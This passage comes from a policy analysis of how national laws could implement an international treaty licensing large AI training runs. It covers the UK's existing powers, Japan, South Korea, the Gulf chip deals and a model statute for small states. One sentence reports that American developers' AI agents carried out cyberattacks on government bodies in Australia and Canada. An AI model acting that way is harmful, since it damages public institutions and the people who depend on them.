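| Waiting period with a binding power to object | Yes | Only if the treaty accepts silence as approval |
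| License above a higher threshold than the treaty's | Only above that threshold | No |
| License for every run the treaty covers | Yes | Yes |

American merger law shows how a waiting period can work. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, during which officials can demand more information and go to court to block the deal. If an AI developer gave notice on 15 January, a 30-day wait would end in mid-February, well before training began. The version of the MIRI treaty in which silence counts as approval would fit this model if an official's objection bound the developer, but the version that requires written approval would not.

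A higher national threshold would ease the burden on companies but would not meet the treaty's requirements. Besides the drafts already described, Scholefield and colleagues list proposed limits of 10^23 operations from Tolga Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. A licensing requirement that started at 10^26 would be too high to satisfy any of these proposals, and one that started at 10^27 would not even cover the Californian company's run.

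The MIRI agreement would also require approval from the international technical body, so a national authority could not lawfully grant approval alone. The national statute would have to keep the ban in place until both bodies had approved, and the 45-day deadline would have to leave time for the international review.

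## States with no frontier AI law as treaty parties

Most states have no law on frontier models, so their legislatures have no notification duty to turn into a license. Some of these states host developers or large data centers that a licensing treaty would have to cover. Others host neither, but a developer could move a training run there to escape the rules at home.

### Developers, data centers or neither

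The laws a state would have to enact depend mostly on which AI developers and data centers it hosts. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a very large AI data center campus, and many small states have nothing comparable.

A developer and its chips can also be in different countries. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. Training the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. If the chips were abroad, the UAE could have regulated the developer but not entered the data center.

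A company whose home state refused it a license could ship a thousand H100 chips to a state with no frontier AI law, train the model there and copy the weights home before the next 90-day update of the chip register. At half their peak 8-bit speed, the chips would perform 10^24 operations in less than 12 days. They would have cost about $31 million in 2025, at the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 of them.

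Because so few companies make AI chips, treaty parties could make AI development harder in states outside the treaty by refusing to sell them chips. But they could not recall chips already sold, and buyers could resell those. The treaty would therefore work better if small states joined, even those with nothing to regulate yet.

| What the state hosts | Minimum law |
|---|---|
| A frontier developer | A license for each training run, including runs that its companies carry out abroad, and a duty to hand over plans, code and data |
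| Large data centers | A register of chips, a duty on operators to turn away unlicensed runs, and a right of entry for inspectors |
| Neither | A ban on unlicensed training, a contact office and a regular declaration that there is nothing to report |

A state with both developers and data centers would need the first two sets of rules. Whether a state has anything to declare also depends on the treaty's thresholds. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, a state would have to declare even a single university cluster of more than 16 H100s.

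### The United Kingdom

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but its government has not introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026, a committee of senior members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham whether it would. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

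Britain regulates most AI systems when they are used, whereas a licensing treaty would cover their development. In a September answer to a member of the House of Lords, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government said that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". A hospital regulator can check an AI tool that doctors use, but it has no reason to know about a training run.

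The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, tests frontier models, sometimes before release, but has no legal right to do so. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Developers' voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, hear about incidents or get a company to act when they disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of controls on training and internal use and the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

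This access is fragile. The American government asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had no legal claim to the models while the request stood.

A second parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has called for a law. It wanted a new oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). The government replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators. In a September letter to the Commons committee's chair, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, had said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

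On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds gave the main argument against a national law. He rejected a legal duty to test models before release because Britain might lose access to the most advanced ones (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator.

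Some evidence supports this concern. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. But the gap between Britain and the EU is only four percentage points, and other EU rules, such as those on privacy, may explain part of it.

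Reynolds's argument is also much weaker against a treaty. If every major market imposed the same duty, a developer would gain little by avoiding Britain. And a training license would apply where the training happens, so an American company that only sold its models in Britain would not need a British license.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. The principles of openness and independent checks could lead to declarations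 and inspections. But none of the principles requires developers to ask permission before training, so Britain could sign such a compact and still be far from ready for a licensing treaty.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, is mainly a plan for government action. It set up a headquarters of cabinet ministers under the prime minister to direct AI policy. The act tells companies to cooperate with the government's measures and lets officials investigate harmful uses and give advice. It contains no penalties, so a developer that ignored a request for its training plans would not break any enforceable rule. The headquarters could coordinate treaty work among ministries, but the Diet, Japan's parliament, would have to create the reporting duty, the license and the sanctions.

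Japan has previously legislated for a treaty before ratifying it. Its chemical weapons law, which requires permission to make the most dangerous substances, dates from April 1995, two weeks after a cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Japan ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention that September.

South Korea has more existing law to build on. Its AI Basic Act is a general statute that promotes the industry, requires labels on AI-generated content and regulates "high-impact" uses such as medical devices. Developers of models above a compute threshold set by government decree must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate violations and order a company to stop or correct them.

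None of this amounts to a license, because a developer can train first and report afterwards. The act contains no power to refuse permission, and the decree that sets the compute figure could not add one. The National Assembly would have to add it, and would also have to raise the maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). The act excludes AI used only for national defense or security, which would be another gap if the treaty covered military models.

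### Australia, Canada, India and the Gulf states

Australia, Canada and India decided against a general AI law or failed to pass one in 2025. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and relied on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise regulators. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law at that stage.

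States with no frontier AI law have their own reasons to want a treaty. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions reports that American developers' AI agents carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia and Canada. Neither country could have prevented such an attack by regulating its own developers.

The Gulf states matter more for their chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At half their peak 8-bit speed, that many chips would perform 10^26 operations in two weeks or less. The approval set security and reporting conditions, so both companies already have to account for their chips to the US government, which could waive that duty. To join a treaty, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would need to put similar duties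 into their own law and give their officials the legal power to stop a customer's training run.

### Could British ministers license a training run today?

A government without an AI law might try to use its existing powers over exports, investment, buildings or energy. Britain is a good test case because its ministers have broad powers of this kind.

Suppose a London company plans to train a model on 10,000 H100s that it already owns, in its own British data center. The 30-day run will use about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company will keep the model in-house. Britain has ratified a treaty that requires a license for the run, but Parliament has passed no new act.

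In Britain, even a ratified treaty gives companies new duties only through legislation. English courts have held since the *Case of Proclamations* (1610) that the government cannot create offenses by decree. Without a new act, ministers would have to find the power to require declarations and licenses in an existing one.

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers require licenses for goods and technology that leave the UK, including to carry out an international obligation. They could use it to control the transfer of model weights abroad. The act does not apply to the London company, because the company is sending nothing abroad.

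The Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act 1939 still lets ministers regulate imports. They could require a license for each shipment of AI chips, which would help them build a chip register. Licensing would not cover the 10,000 chips already in the data center. Ministers might add a condition to future licenses that forbids unapproved training, but a company could argue that a power over imports does not extend to how it uses its own chips years later.

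Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can review and block acquisitions that threaten national security. The act covers equipment and information as well as companies, and ministers can look back up to five years, so in theory they could examine a company's purchase of AI chips. But they would have to suspect that the purchase itself had created a risk, and buyers of equipment don't have to notify them or wait for approval. Ministers could use the act to review an occasional deal, such as a hostile state's company renting a British cluster, but not to require every developer to apply for a licence.

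**Buildings and energy.** A new data center needs planning permission. In *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), Britain's highest court held that a planning condition must serve a planning purpose and relate to the development. A condition could therefore limit a data center's noise but almost certainly not its FLOP. Energy rules have the same problem and would also miss small sites. A thousand H100s with their servers and cooling draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories.

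The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets UK ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious harm. They could probably halt a training run that they had good reason to think was about to cause a disaster. These powers could not support a permanent licensing system, because the regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and the maximum sentence for breaking them is three months in prison.

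In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not become law by the end of November. As Smith describes it, the clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. Smith's account also suggests that the clause would apply to a developer if an essential service, such as an energy company, relied on its model. The London company doesn't supply its model to anyone, and even a developer that did would not need permission to train one.

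According to Breese, Narayan told an audience at Labour's 2026 conference that copyright already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, called this an overstatement. A developer that copies protected work without permission risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the state does not forbid the training. The London company could avoid this risk by buying licenses for its data from publishers, who have no duty to consider whether the model is dangerous.

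Ministers have the most control over publicly funded computers. Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, could perform 10^24 operations in about two days. Without a new act, the government could make approval a condition of using Isambard-AI, but it could not impose that condition on a private data center.

The London company could therefore start training on the planned day. A binding order from the UN Security Council might change this, since the United Nations Act 1946 lets ministers carry out some of the Council's decisions without a new act of Parliament. But in *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court struck down orders made under the 1946 act to freeze terrorism suspects' assets, because Parliament had not clearly authorised ministers to interfere with basic rights in this way.

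Passing a short statute before ratifying would be safer. Britain did this with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which requires a license to make or use Schedule 1 chemicals. The act became law about six weeks before Britain ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Copying another country's law

A state could save time by copying a law that already works elsewhere, but every available law was written for a purpose other than carrying out the treaty. A copy of the EU's AI Act, for example, might not apply to a foreign-owned data center that trained models only for customers abroad, because the act's duties depend on where a model is marketed.

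Copying legislation would work much better if the treaty came with a model act. VERTIC or a similar group could prepare versions for different legal systems. Each legislature would still have to fit the text to its own courts, police powers and rules on official secrets.

A state with data centers but few AI experts could also rely on another party's judgment. Its law could require anyone renting a large cluster to show a license from the developer's home authority, which would assess the training plan. The host state would still need the power to refuse or stop the run, because it would be responsible under the treaty for training on its territory. It would also need a rule for developers from countries outside the treaty, whose governments might not issue licenses.

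### Relying on agreements with developers

Voluntary agreements are quicker than legislation, and AISI has learned a lot through them. They suit evaluation, where both sides gain from finding flaws before release. They are much less suitable for licensing, because developers that should be refused a licence have the least reason to sign.

A government could turn an agreement into a contract with penalties for breach, but the contract would bind only the companies that signed it. A new company could rent chips soon afterward and have no obligations to the government. The American request to keep models from AISI also showed that a third party can interrupt an arrangement between a government and a developer.

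### A short law for a state that hosts nothing

A small state with no developers or large clusters could meet its basic duties with a law of about two pages. In outline, it might provide that:

1. Nobody may carry out a training run above the treaty's threshold without a license, or knowingly supply chips, premises or power for one. The state will issue no licenses until its legislature has approved a procedure for assessing applications.
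2. The thresholds are those in the treaty, and the minister must publish any change within 14 days.
3. Anyone who plans to import, own or operate a chip cluster above the treaty's limit must notify the contact office at least 30 days in advance.
4. The minister must name a contact office, which sends the treaty body a declaration every 90 days, even if there is nothing to report.
5. National officials and the treaty body's inspectors may enter a suspected site with a court warrant, which a judge must be available to consider within 24 hours.
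6. A court may fine offenders, imprison those who act deliberately and confiscate the chips.

The first clause prevents a company from arriving and claiming that no rule applies to it. It also spares the state from hiring experts to judge applications it may never receive. If an investor later wanted to build a large data center, the legislature would have to pass a fuller law first.

A nil declaration, which states that there is nothing to report, is only useful if someone has checked. The contact office could ask customs for records of imported AI chips, and ask universities and internet companies what they own. Electricity records would help find large sites, but a cluster just above Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s would draw only about 22 kilowatts and be easy to miss.

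Nuclear safeguards show the risk of making the duties too light. From the 1970s, the IAEA let states with little or no nuclear material sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspended most reporting and inspections. In 2005 its board decided the protocol was a weakness, because the agency could not check whether those states still qualified. The revised version requires a first report on any nuclear material and allows inspections. Saudi Arabia kept the old version while it was building its first research reactor, and gave it up only at the end of 2024. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by requiring states, from the start, to file declarations even when they have nothing to report and to give inspectors access.

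### Cost and outside help

The contact office would cost little, since two officials in an existing ministry could probably send the declarations and answer the treaty body's questions, with help from customs and the police. Drafting the law may be harder, as many governments found with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The record of Resolution 1540 suggests that an international order to legislate does not solve that problem by itself.

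States with data centers would need engineers who can check chips and computing records, and could pay them with fees charged to operators. States with frontier developers would pay the most because they would also have to judge training plans and test models. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office does not say how much of that is for testing. Few governments could afford an institute like AISI.

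Small states may not need their own institute to assess license applications. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain also chairs an international network on AI measurement and evaluation whose members include the United States, the EU and France. A small state could ask one of these bodies to assess the occasional application and use the applicant's fee to pay for the work. The state would still have to make the final decision, since a foreign institute has no authority to refuse a license under that state's law.

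The treaty could also give small states a reason to legislate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from supplying nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. An AI treaty could likewise bar the sale of large chip clusters to any state that had not passed a law implementing the treaty. A government with no chips would lose nothing by waiting at first, but it would have to pass the law before its first large data center could open.
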